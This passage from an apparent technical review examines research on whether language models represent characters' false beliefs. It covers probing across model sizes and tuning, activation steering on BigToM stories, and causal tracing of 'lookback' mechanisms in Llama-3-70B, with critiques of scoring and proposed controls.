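Jung and colleagues then had the models list who perceived each sentence, deleted every sentence that the character had not perceived, and asked the question about what remained. Scores went up, especially on false beliefs. The deletions turn a question about belief into a question about the facts of a shorter story, which these models were already good at answering.

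These findings are based on the answers of models from 2023 and 2024, not their activations. But they fit the probing results, in which the separate components are easier to find than their combination. They also show why a probe for perceptual access should not count as a belief probe. A model may have accurate information about who saw the swap and still fail to work out what follows from it.

### What a decisive control would vary

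A better dataset would separate Noor's belief from the words that usually go with it. The table below compares her belief with the shortcut rule's answer for several endings to the story.

| What happens to Noor | What she believes is in the pitcher | What the shortcut rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| She does not see the swap | Oat milk | Oat milk |
| She sees the swap | Almond milk | Almond milk |
| She does not see the swap but hears her coworker pouring and naming the almond milk | Almond milk | Oat milk |
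| She does not see the swap, but her coworker tells her about it later | Almond milk | Oat milk |
| She does not see the swap but finds a freshly emptied almond milk carton beside the pitcher, and the oat milk poured away | Almond milk | Oat milk |
| She sees the swap, but the almond milk comes out of a carton labelled "oat milk" | Oat milk | Almond milk |

The multiplication from the start of this section still holds for all of these endings if S stands for whether Noor's belief matches the facts, instead of whether she saw the swap. But now no single phrase determines S, so the reader has to work it out from what Noor saw, heard or could infer.

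Each new ending needs a closely matched control, or it will add new cues that a probe could read. For example, the version in which the coworker tells Noor about the swap mentions almond milk once more than the original does. In a control version, the coworker could tell the manager instead, with Noor out of earshot. The two texts would then differ in one name, and only the version in which Noor is told would change her belief. FANToM already contains some similar material, since in its true-belief conversations the others tell the returning person what they missed.

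The stories should also vary which state they mention first, the original or the current one. For example, a story can first say that the pitcher now holds almond milk, then explain that Noor had filled it with oat milk. Some of the changes should be improvements, such as fresh flowers replacing wilted ones, so that bad news no longer indicates which statement is true.

Researchers should then train the probe only on the ordinary stories, in which Noor either sees the swap or does not, and test it on the new endings. If it gave the right label both when she was told about the swap and when the carton misled her, the shortcut rule could not explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because probes often do worse on unfamiliar text of any kind. Testing a probe for the oracle's label on the same stories would help. If that probe still worked and the belief probe did not, the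 unfamiliar wording would be a less likely cause, and the belief probe would probably have learned something narrower than belief.

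## How size, instruction tuning and preference training change what probes find

Most of the numbers so far come from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is one model at one stage of training. Developers usually start by training a base model only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on example instructions and answers, and preference training trains it on judgements of which answers are better. Bortoletto and colleagues used 12 models to test how size and tuning affect what a probe can read.

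The researchers probed twelve models. Five were Pythia base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and three were Llama-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. Three more were the "chat" versions of those Llama-2 models, which went through both instruction tuning and preference training. The twelfth was a version of Pythia-6.9B with instruction tuning only. For every layer of every model, the researchers trained one probe for the protagonist's label and one for the oracle's.

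### Facts in the first layers, beliefs in the middle

Probes can decode the oracle's label within the first few layers. Their accuracy quickly approaches 100%, sooner in larger models. Accuracy on the protagonist's label rises only in the middle layers. Most of the models show this pattern, whatever their size or family.

The layer profile fits two explanations equally well. The model may first work out what is in the pitcher and then combine that with what Noor saw, or it may follow the shortcut rule, which also combines two cues, "does not see" and the order of the two milks.

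How accurate the belief probes become depends on the model:

| Models compared | What differs | Accuracy on the protagonist's label |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B and Llama-2-13B | Family and amount of training text | About 60% and about 80% |
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | Instruction tuning and preference training | Up to 29 points higher in the chat model |
| Llama-2-70B, base and chat | Instruction tuning and preference training | Marginally higher in the chat model |
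| Pythia-6.9B, base and tuned | Instruction tuning only | Up to 26 points higher in the tuned model |

### Size or training text?

All the Llama-2 models read 2 trillion tokens of text in training, and all the Pythia base models read 300 billion. Comparisons within a family therefore isolate the effect of size fairly well. Taking the best layer of each base model, Bortoletto and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve:

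accuracy = a + b × log(number of parameters)

On this curve, accuracy rises by the same number of points each time model size doubles. The curve fits both families closely, with an R² of 0.98 for Llama-2 and 0.96 for Pythia, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For the Llama-2 chat models, a straight line fits better, meaning that each extra billion parameters adds the same number of points. But each Llama-2 fit uses only three models, and a curve with two adjustable numbers will often pass close to three points. The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

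Size can't explain the 20-point gap between Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B, because the two models are nearly the same size. The researchers think the gap probably arose because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. But the two families' training text also differs in content, so this comparison can't show whether the amount of text caused the gap.

Following one model through training is a better test. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* with OLMo 2, a model family whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They studied the models' answers instead of their activations, using the 12 story plots from the GPT-3 study in 16 versions each. The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved towards the end of the first stage of training. The smallest did not, despite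 being trained on a large amount of text, and the Pythia models stayed at chance at every size. In the statistical analysis, size helped only in combination with a large volume of training text.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models from five families and found that only the number of parameters predicted accuracy. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about eight points, while the amount of training text had no significant independent effect. But they tested for separate effects of size and training text, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only when a model has plenty of both. They also compared finished models from different families, which differ in many other ways.

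Size alone did not determine accuracy in their data either. OLMo 2 13B was the most accurate model at 74.5%, ahead of OLMo 2 32B. The 41 models averaged 56.4%, and only 14 reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character had seen the move.

### What OLMo 2 learned first

Rivière and colleagues also gave the models sentences about the facts of a story to complete, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". The models generally learned to complete these earlier than the belief sentences, and completed them more accurately. This resembles the probing results, in which probes can read the oracle label even from Pythia-70m but can read the protagonist's label only from a larger or better-trained model.

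OLMo 2 13B still confused the characters. The character who moves the object always knows where it is, but when the researchers asked about that character's belief, the model favoured the old location if the *other* character had missed the move. It may have represented that someone in the story was mistaken without tracking who. BigToM's labels would not reveal this because they cover only one character's beliefs per story.

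Some of the apparent progress also depends on the word "thinks". Models are more likely to choose the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". This raises accuracy when John didn't see the book being moved and lowers it when he did. People often use "thinks" for beliefs that may be wrong, and models could learn that association from text. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in human readers, about as strong as in a typical model, but among models it grew with size.

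*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models from six families. Larger models did much better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. In OLMo 2, the bias towards the old location after the word "thinks" appeared during pretraining, before any instruction tuning. If true-belief scores fall as models grow, a rise in false-belief scores is therefore only weak support for the probing results.

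### The change between 3B and 7B

Steele and colleagues removed some of these cues with a very short task. Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers varied who painted last, so a model that repeats the last colour does well in one order and badly in the other.

All three models with about 3 billion parameters had trouble with the task. Pythia-2.8B followed the last colour, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders. At 7B, models from three families solved it in either order.

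The paper describes this as a change between 3B and 7B across five model families, but it tested only Qwen2.5 on both sides of that change. The other small models come from different families than the other large ones. Pythia is an especially poor guide to what 3B models can do, because it stayed at chance at every size in the OLMo 2 comparison. The evidence for a size boundary therefore comes mostly from comparing two Qwen models.

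Even that difference was partly due to the prompt. When the researchers put four worked examples before the question, Qwen2.5-3B again scored 87%, but now did equally well in both orders. The smaller model could evidently infer what Carol believed, but needed the examples to show it what to do. This is the difference between capability (what a model can do) and elicitation (whether a given prompt gets it to do it).

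Examples did not help the 3B model with the two-colour texts, which state both Anna's belief and a conflicting fact. They made its answers depend on the order of the two sentences, whereas they raised the base Qwen2.5-7B to 95% on questions about the belief. So between these sizes, Qwen may improve more at keeping a belief separate from a conflicting fact than at inferring a belief from what someone saw.

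Existing probes cannot show whether beliefs become readable at the same point, because the smallest Llama-2 model that Bortoletto and colleagues probed already has 7 billion parameters, and their Pythia probes performed poorly throughout.

### How much tuning adds

Belief probes score up to 29 points higher on the chat version of Llama-2-7B than on its base version. They also do better on this chat model than on the base Llama-2-13B, which is almost twice its size.

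The 26-point gain for Pythia-6.9B is less impressive. The tuned model's probes are about as accurate as those on Pythia-12B, or roughly 60%, which would put the base model at about 34%, far worse than guessing. The 26 points may instead be the gain at whichever layer showed the largest difference, but either way, much of it is a recovery from below-chance scores. The data split probably caused those scores, and if so, the recovery is little evidence of a better representation of belief. The Llama-2-7B result is more convincing because its chat version rises to over 80%, well above chance.

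Better probes did not always go with better answers. The same paper gives each Llama-2 model's scores on Forward Belief, the task of working out what the protagonist believes:

| Model | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 52% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama-2-13B, chat | 84% | 56% | 47% |
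| Llama-2-70B, base | 90% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-2-70B, chat | 69% | 75% | 56% |

At 70B parameters, tuning made the protagonist's label slightly easier for probes to read, but it cut the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly from 78% to 56%. The scoring method may partly explain this drop. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, which may suit a base model better than one trained to write replies.

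The 7B scores probably don't measure anything about belief. The base model scored 44% in every column, including those for BigToM's two other tasks. This is what we would expect if it always chose the same one of the two options and the right answer was in the same position in both versions of each story. The chat model's scores are almost exactly what it would get by always choosing the other option. So the probes gained 29 points, but the apparent gain in the models' answers may only reflect a change in which option they chose.

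### Separating the two kinds of tuning

The Llama-2 chat models received both instruction tuning and preference training, so probing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Probe accuracy rose 26 points in the tuned Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that probes can improve without preference training. But the difference between that gain and Llama-2's 29 points does not measure the effect of preference training, because the models, their training text and their starting accuracies all differ.

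OLMo 2 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version after instruction tuning, another after a form of preference training called DPO, and another after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rivière and colleagues tested them all and found that the 13B model's accuracy hardly changed on passages that end with "thinks". It improved markedly on false-belief passages without that word, where the base model had scored below chance. The researchers credit both instruction tuning and preference training for this improvement. They consider these false-belief passages the most diagnostic because the wording gives no clue that the belief is false.

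Other behavioural results show smaller effects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had higher odds of answering correctly than base models, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 58%. Tuning also weakened the effect of "thinks", although further training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. However, their "instruct" group mixes models that were trained differently. The Llama 3 models had both instruction tuning and preference training, while K2-V2 had only instruction tuning.

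In the 41-model comparison, instruction tuning had no significant effect on accuracy, and the base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the best performers. Models had to complete a sentence, which is more natural for a base model, so Trott and colleagues also gave the passages to 21 tuned models as questions. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%.

Training probes on the successive versions of OLMo 2 would help separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training. If probes predicted the label for the protagonist's belief more accurately after instruction tuning, but did not improve further after preference training with DPO, preference training would be an unlikely source of the improvement.

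### New machinery or better use of the old?

Tuning could build a new way of representing beliefs or strengthen one the base model already has. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this question for a simpler ability, tracking which object is in which box. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with "Box F contains the".

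Researchers found 72 attention heads that perform this task in the base model LLaMA-7B. Some locate the right object in the text, and others fetch its name. They then looked for the same heads in three tuned versions of the model. To test whether those heads were enough, they replaced the output of every other head with its average, which removes any information specific to the text.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
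|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The heads found in the base model account for most of the accuracy of every tuned model. The two arithmetic models also use additional heads, but these do the same kinds of work. The researchers also ran a text through an arithmetic model, took the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name, and put them into LLaMA-7B. This alone raised LLaMA-7B to the tuned model's accuracy. The base model could already use the improved information, which suggests that tuning did not create an entirely new mechanism.

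This makes it plausible that tuning also strengthens existing belief representations, though the comparison with Llama-2-chat is imperfect. The large gains in tracking boxes came from tuning on arithmetic, while Vicuna, the version tuned on conversations and the closest counterpart to a chat model, barely improved.

Steele and colleagues provide evidence that bears more directly on belief. Base models answered questions about beliefs and facts correctly when given four worked examples. The part of the activations that holds the answer was much the same before and after tuning. They conclude that, for simple beliefs, tuning changes what a prompt elicits more than what the model represents.

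Two experiments could show whether this also explains the jump in Llama-2-7B's probe results. The first would train a probe on the chat model and test it on the base model. If the probe worked on both, tuning probably strengthened a signal the base model already had. The second would probe the base model after giving it a few worked examples. If the protagonist's label then became as readable as in the chat model, much of the 29-point gain would come from how the model processes the text and would not require a new representation of belief.

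## Changing false-belief answers by steering activations

Mistral-7B-Instruct often answered false-belief questions wrongly even though a probe could read the right answer from its activations. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct these answers by steering the activations, and their best vector raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%. The vector may have made the model better at taking account of what the character saw, or it may only have pushed its answers away from what was true in the story.

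### Adding a direction to the best heads

The method, inference-time intervention, comes from Kenneth Li and others, who developed it to make models' answers more truthful. It has four steps:

1. Train a probe on every attention head.
2. Keep the K heads whose probes are most accurate on validation examples. For Mistral, K = 16 gave the steadiest results.
3. Take a direction from the weights of each chosen head's probe.
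4. While the model writes its answer, add that direction to the head's activations.

For layer l, the steered attention step is

x_(l+1) = x_l + Σ_h Q_h [ Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h ]

Here x_l is the residual stream entering the layer, and the sum runs over the layer's heads. P_h maps the residual stream into the head's smaller space, Att_h brings in information from other tokens, and Q_h maps the result back. In the last term, which is the intervention, θ_h is the chosen direction, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength, so α = 10 shifts a head's activations by ten standard deviations. This term is zero for heads outside the chosen K.

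Zhu and colleagues compared four kinds of direction. These are Mistral's scores on Forward Belief:

| Direction added | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "protagonist true" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "oracle true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "protagonist true, oracle false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

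The random directions were applied to heads chosen for their four-way probes, which also supply the joint direction in the last row. The random directions had no effect, so the improvement depends on the direction used, and simply disturbing those heads is not enough to produce it.

Surprisingly, the protagonist direction did nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the facts overpowered it. A simpler explanation is that this direction doesn't favour either milk in Noor's story, because the protagonist's label is "True" for almond milk if she sees the swap and for oat milk if she misses it. The two directions that worked both favour a factually false statement, which in these stories describes the original state of things, so they may merely push answers away from the facts.

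### Better tracking or a push away from the facts?

The three scores are enough to check this. The true-belief score counts the scenarios in which the model gets both versions right plus those in which it gets only the true-belief version right. The false-belief score does the same for the other version. So

share with exactly one version right = TB + FB − 2 × Both

where TB and FB are the true-belief and false-belief scores. The two versions of a Forward Belief scenario offer the same two answers. A model that gets exactly one version right has therefore given the same answer to both, ignoring what the character saw. If it is right only in the true-belief version, it said "almond milk" both times. If it is right only in the false-belief version, it said "oat milk" both times.

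| Model | Both right | Current state both times | Original state both times | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 31% | 64% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B, joint direction | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 37% | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint direction | 38% | 25% | 36% | 1% |

Steering made Mistral's answers depend more on what the character saw. The share of scenarios with both versions right grew by 27 points, while the share with exactly one version right fell from 66% to 35%. If steering had only pushed answers away from the facts, scenarios would have moved from the "current state" column to the "original state" column, which grew by only 6 points.

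In DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, by contrast, steering barely changed the joint score. The false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, a gain as large as Mistral's, but the true-belief score fell from 73% to 63%. The share of scenarios in which the model got exactly one version right rose from 46% to 61%, and the share in which it gave the original state both times rose from 10% to 36%. Its joint score after steering was 38%, slightly lower than the 40% it reached with random directions.

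Mistral's improvement also implies that the unsteered model already had information, in some form, about whether Noor saw the swap, but often failed to use it in its answer. The researchers add the same vector in both versions of a story, so the vector can't contain this information. When steered Mistral answers both versions correctly, the information must come from its own processing of the story.

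### What changed in the answers

Zhu and colleagues print the Forward Belief answers that steering changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. These answers show complications in how the graders marked them and how the researchers ordered the options.

Each question has two options, a and b. In every scenario for which the paper prints both versions, the right answer has the same letter in both. A model that always picks "a" would therefore get both versions right in about half the scenarios and neither right in the rest. Joint scoring normally keeps a model from getting credit for always choosing the same letter, but it doesn't do so here.

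Mistral's gains don't come from a habit of favoring one letter, since 18 of the 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected changed from b to a and 15 from a to b. But in 13 of the 33, the unsteered model had already stated the right belief beside the wrong letter. In one story, a cat crushes a chef's tomatoes while he is away. Mistral picked the letter for "crushed", then wrote that the chef believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. The graders marked this wrong, and steering changed the letter to match the written belief. Without these 13 cases, the gain would be 20 points instead of 33.

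Grading also accounts for part of the drop in accuracy on true-belief stories. The grader marked ten previously right answers wrong after steering, but in three of them Mistral gave the right letter in a form the grader did not accept. In Noor's story, for instance, it wrote "a" and then began commenting on the question.

DeepSeek's changes look much more like a habit. Of the 37 false-belief answers whose marks changed, 35 went from b to a, including five that had been right. The unsteered model probably leaned towards b, which would explain why it got neither version right in 17% of scenarios. Steering removed most of that lean, so the rise in answers that ignore what the character saw may partly reflect an existing bias that the lean had hidden. Either way, DeepSeek's joint score stayed flat, so there is no sign that its tracking improved.

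Steered Mistral also often added a remark about time. In one answer, a teacher believes his projector is ready to use "before the power outage". In another, which is cut off in print, a pastry chef believes her cake mould is clean "at the start of" something. The corresponding unsteered answers contain no such remarks. In a true-belief story, a bonsai grower watches the wind snap off some branches, but steered Mistral wrongly answered that he believes they are still there, adding "initially". The joint direction may therefore shift some answers to an earlier moment in the story.

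In BigToM's false-belief stories, the correct answer always matches the earlier state, so steering could raise accuracy either by strengthening belief tracking or by favouring the earlier state. A story in which Noor misses the swap from oat milk to almond milk, but her coworker tells her about it later, would separate these possibilities. Steered Mistral should answer "almond milk" if the direction strengthens belief tracking, but change its answer to "oat milk" if the direction favours the earlier state.

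### Other tasks and other stories

The researchers also applied the joint direction from Forward Belief to the two other BigToM tasks, predicting an action and inferring a belief from an action. For comparison, they steered the model on each task with directions from probes trained on that task. Each table cell lists the true-belief score, the false-belief score and the share of questions answered correctly in both versions.

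| Model and task | Unsteered | Direction from Forward Belief | Direction from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Forward Action | 92 / 30 / 26 | 90 / 40 / 33 | 88 / 41 / 31 |
| Mistral, Backward Belief | 91 / 22 / 16 | 73 / 38 / 22 | 61 / 44 / 41 |
| DeepSeek, Forward Action | 77 / 48 / 31 | 75 / 57 / 37 | 75 / 60 / 39 |
| DeepSeek, Backward Belief | 64 / 50 / 29 | 57 / 57 / 28 | 54 / 66 / 31 |

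The transferred direction raised every false-belief score. It raised the joint score by six or seven points in three cases and lowered it by one point in the fourth. This is some evidence that the direction works on tasks other than the one it came from, but the effect on tracking is small. On Forward Action, the transferred direction did about as well as the direction derived from that task.

The largest joint gain in the table, Mistral's rise from 16% to 41% on Backward Belief, is misleading because the share with neither version right also rose, from 3% to 36%. A model that always chose the same letter would produce a similar pattern, although invalid answers could also contribute.

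On ToMi, the BigToM direction raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%. Accuracy on all questions rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%. If false-belief questions make up more than about a quarter of the set, accuracy on the other questions must have fallen.

### Steering without probes

Bortoletto and colleagues tried a simpler method, contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. The researcher takes a story, runs the model on it once with a right answer attached and once with a wrong one, and subtracts the second set of residual stream activations from the first. The steering vector for layer l is the average difference over all training stories:

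v_l = (1/|D|) Σ [ a_l(p, c⁺) − a_l(p, c⁻) ]

D is the set of training examples, p is the story, c⁺ and c⁻ are the right and wrong answers, and a_l is the residual stream at layer l. The researcher multiplies the vector by a strength α and adds the result at every token after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B, this method requires 80 vectors, one per layer, while inference-time intervention requires 5,120 probes.

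The Forward Belief results for the six Llama-2 models are in the same format as before:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Settings behind the three steered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 / 44 / 44 | 66 / 71 / 54 | Three |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56 / 56 / 55 | 70 / 72 / 57 | Three |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 / 44 / 35 | 85 / 88 / 66 | Two |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 / 56 / 47 | 97 / 94 / 91 | One |
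| Llama-2-70B | 90 / 87 / 78 | 99 / 97 / 95 | Three |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69 / 75 / 56 | 92 / 97 / 89 | Two |

The last column matters because most rows combine scores from different interventions. For Llama-2-7B, the true-belief score comes from steering layer 11, the false-belief score from layer 31 and the joint score from layer 0, so no single steered model achieved all three. Some of the reported settings have a strength of zero, meaning no steering, and no score falls below its unsteered value. These patterns would appear if the researchers had used the test stories to pick the best setting for each score, which would somewhat overstate all the gains.

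Llama-2-13B-chat is the clearest case because its three scores come from the same steering strength and layer. The share of items on which it got exactly one version right fell from 46% to 9%. It got both versions right on 91%, which it could not have done by always choosing the same letter. By the test that DeepSeek failed, steering greatly improved this model's belief tracking. The improvement is also larger than Mistral's, although the two experiments used different models and methods.

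The 7B models did not improve in this way. Without steering, Llama-2-7B scored 44% in all nine cells (three scores on three tasks), as a model would if it always picked the same letter. Always picking the other letter would give 56%. The best joint score from any reported setting was 54% for the base model and 57% for the chat model, so steering may only have changed which letter the models picked.

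The Pythia models show the same thing more clearly. Three of them scored 44% in all nine cells without steering. Inference-time intervention moved two of the three to 54% in all nine, and did the same for the much smaller Pythia-70M. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to learn to track beliefs equally well on every task, though Bortoletto and colleagues count these results as consistent improvements. The steering strength was 20, which shifts the activations in each chosen head by twenty standard deviations, far outside their range on ordinary text.

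### Perspective or correctness?

Bortoletto and colleagues build each vector by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. They interpret the vectors as the direction for taking another agent's perspective, but the vectors could instead represent correctness.

Suppose u is the difference in activations between "oat milk" and "almond milk", and r is whatever distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. The activations for the right answer minus those for the wrong answer are then r + u when Noor misses the swap and r − u when she sees it. If the training set contains both versions, u cancels and the average is r. This would explain why the vector can raise both scores together instead of pushing every answer towards the original state. But r could still represent either "this is what Noor believes" or "this is the right answer", because the right answer on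 Forward Belief always matches Noor's belief, so both predict the same labels.

Steering toward correct answers would explain some of the results at least as well as steering representations of belief. A model can answer true-belief questions by reporting the facts, without considering anyone's perspective, yet steering raised the true-belief score of Llama-2-13B from 52% to 85%. Vectors from Forward Belief also raised Llama-2-13B-chat's scores on Backward Belief from 72 / 48 / 31 to 97 / 94 / 87, well above the human scores, although the stories in that task leave uncertainty about the answer. The steered model may have become better at choosing the answer that BigToM's template treats as correct, without necessarily inferring the belief. On Forward Action, where the options describe actions instead of beliefs, its joint score rose only from 38% to 54%.

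The paper includes a control that might have helped, using stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor works. Bortoletto and colleagues report that steering improved all 12 models on these stories, and they conclude that it does not harm other abilities. But all 24 scores in the control table, steered and unsteered, are identical to the models' true-belief scores on Forward Belief. Different stories would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the table may repeat the true-belief results by mistake.

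Researchers could directly test whether the belief vector represents Noor's perspective or just correctness by asking steered models what is actually in the pitcher when she has missed the swap. A vector for her perspective should push the answer towards oat milk, which is wrong here, while a vector for correctness should leave "almond milk" unchanged or make it more likely. Researchers could also build a vector from right and wrong answers to quiz questions that involve no characters. If it improved false-belief answers as much as the belief vector did, there would be little reason to call the belief vector a representation of perspective.

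### Reliability and side effects

Contrastive activation addition also has uneven effects on other behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that vectors that help on average can have no effect or the opposite effect on some prompts, and that some behaviours hardly respond at all. Steering had similarly mixed effects on DeepSeek's Forward Belief answers. Across both versions, it corrected 38 answers and made 21 correct ones wrong.

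Braun found that behaviours respond more reliably to steering when the individual differences between positive and negative training activations point in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example separate well along the steering vector. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The first property is easy to work out for the Noor example. The two differences are r + u and r − u, and the steering vector is r. If r and u are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between each difference and the vector is

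|r| / √(|r|² + |u|²)

If the difference between the two milks, u, is three times as long as r, the similarity is only about 0.32. So a vector for belief could be unreliable simply because each story's details outweigh what the right answers have in common. Researchers could measure this on BigToM before steering, and compare the 7B models with Llama-2-13B-chat to see whether this effect explains why only the larger model improved so much.

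Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. If that holds for beliefs, a vector that improves false-belief answers need not be the direction the model uses to represent beliefs. Interchange interventions, which use activations from real runs of the model, avoid part of this problem.

To check for side effects, Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral with and without the joint direction on four unrelated benchmarks. With the direction, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 57.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 70.0% to 71.1%, and its scores on two other language tests changed by half a point or less. The direction evidently does not damage the model's general knowledge or grasp of English.

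However, these benchmarks require short answers, so they can miss the loss of text quality that earlier researchers saw at high steering strengths. In two of the true-belief stories that steered Mistral got wrong, it answered with a letter and then started copying out the story again. The benchmarks also contain nothing like BigToM's stories, where steering a model away from the facts would do the most harm. Neither paper reports how steered models answer plain factual questions about those stories.

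## Tracing how a model works out what a character believes

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the steps a model takes to get from a story to its answer, steps that probing and steering don't reveal. They proposed an algorithm and used interchange interventions to check whether Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024, follows it.

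### The CausalToM stories

The method needs pairs of stories that differ in one chosen respect. BigToM stories can rarely be paired this way, because changing one event can make the rest of a story meaningless. For example, if opening a gate releases flood water, a version in which the gate stays shut needs a different continuation. The researchers therefore built a new dataset, CausalToM, from four templates and lists of 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 contents.

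In the running example, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Three of the four templates add sentences about who can observe whom. The prompt also includes the rules that a character has a belief about a container only after acting on it or observing the action, and that otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

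| Question | No visibility sentences | Bob can observe Carla, but she cannot observe him |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | Beer | Beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | Unknown | Coffee |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | Coffee | Coffee |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 15 models that the researchers tested, only three scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences:

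| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Llama-2-13B, one of the base models that Bortoletto and colleagues probed, scored 33% and 12%, though it may have had trouble with the answer format as well as the task.

Each intervention experiment used 80 samples that the model answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds on these stories but don't explain its mistakes.

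### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The approach is called causal abstraction. It treats an explanation of the model as a small program that makes testable predictions:

1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task, with named variables for its intermediate results. One variable might record whether the answer is the first drink in the story or the second.
2. Propose a place in the model for each variable, such as the residual stream at the last token in layer 40.
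3. Take two stories, an original and a counterfactual. Run the algorithm on the original, but give the variable the value it has in the counterfactual, and note the answer. Then make the matching swap of activations in the model and compare its answer with the algorithm's.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(o, c) = A(o, c) ]

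Here N is the number of pairs, A(o, c) is the algorithm's answer to the original story o when the variable takes its value from the counterfactual c, and M(o, c) is the model's answer after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. The researchers repeated each test at every layer, so a variable shows up as a range of layers with high accuracy.

An IIA of 100% means the algorithm predicted every answer. A different algorithm might have predicted the same answers, so the result is most convincing when the predictions are unusual.

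Swapping a whole residual stream vector moves everything it carries. To narrow this down, the researchers also looked for a smaller set of directions that would have the same effect:

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

The vectors h_o and h_c come from the original and counterfactual runs, and W projects a vector onto the chosen directions. The new vector takes its component along those directions from h_c and the rest from h_o. The researchers used 80 pairs to find directions that produce the algorithm's answer when swapped, and another 80 to validate them.

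### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

The proposed algorithm starts by giving each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind in the text. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. The ID doesn't depend on the word itself, so Carla would be the first character if her sentence came before Bob's.

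The algorithm uses these labels in an operation that the researchers call a lookback. The model copies the same reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. If the pointer and address match, an attention head copies the payload to the later token.

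The matching relies on the ordinary arithmetic of attention. A head multiplies the residual stream r_t at the later token by one matrix to get a query, and the residual stream r_s at each earlier token by another to get a key:

q_t = W_Q r_t and k_s = W_K r_s

attention from t to s ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The pointer and address don't have to be identical, provided that they produce a query and a key with a large dot product.

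Suppose the question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The algorithm answers it with two lookbacks:

1. In the *binding lookback*, the token "coffee" holds the address "second character, second container" and the payload "second drink". The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question supply a matching pointer, so the last token receives "second drink".
2. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the same label at the token "coffee", and the last token receives the word itself.

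Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because they process a story before the question appears. A model can label the information that might matter and fetch it later, instead of working out every possible answer in advance.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the experiments locate each piece of information as follows:

| Layers | Tokens | What the activations carry |
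|---|---|---|
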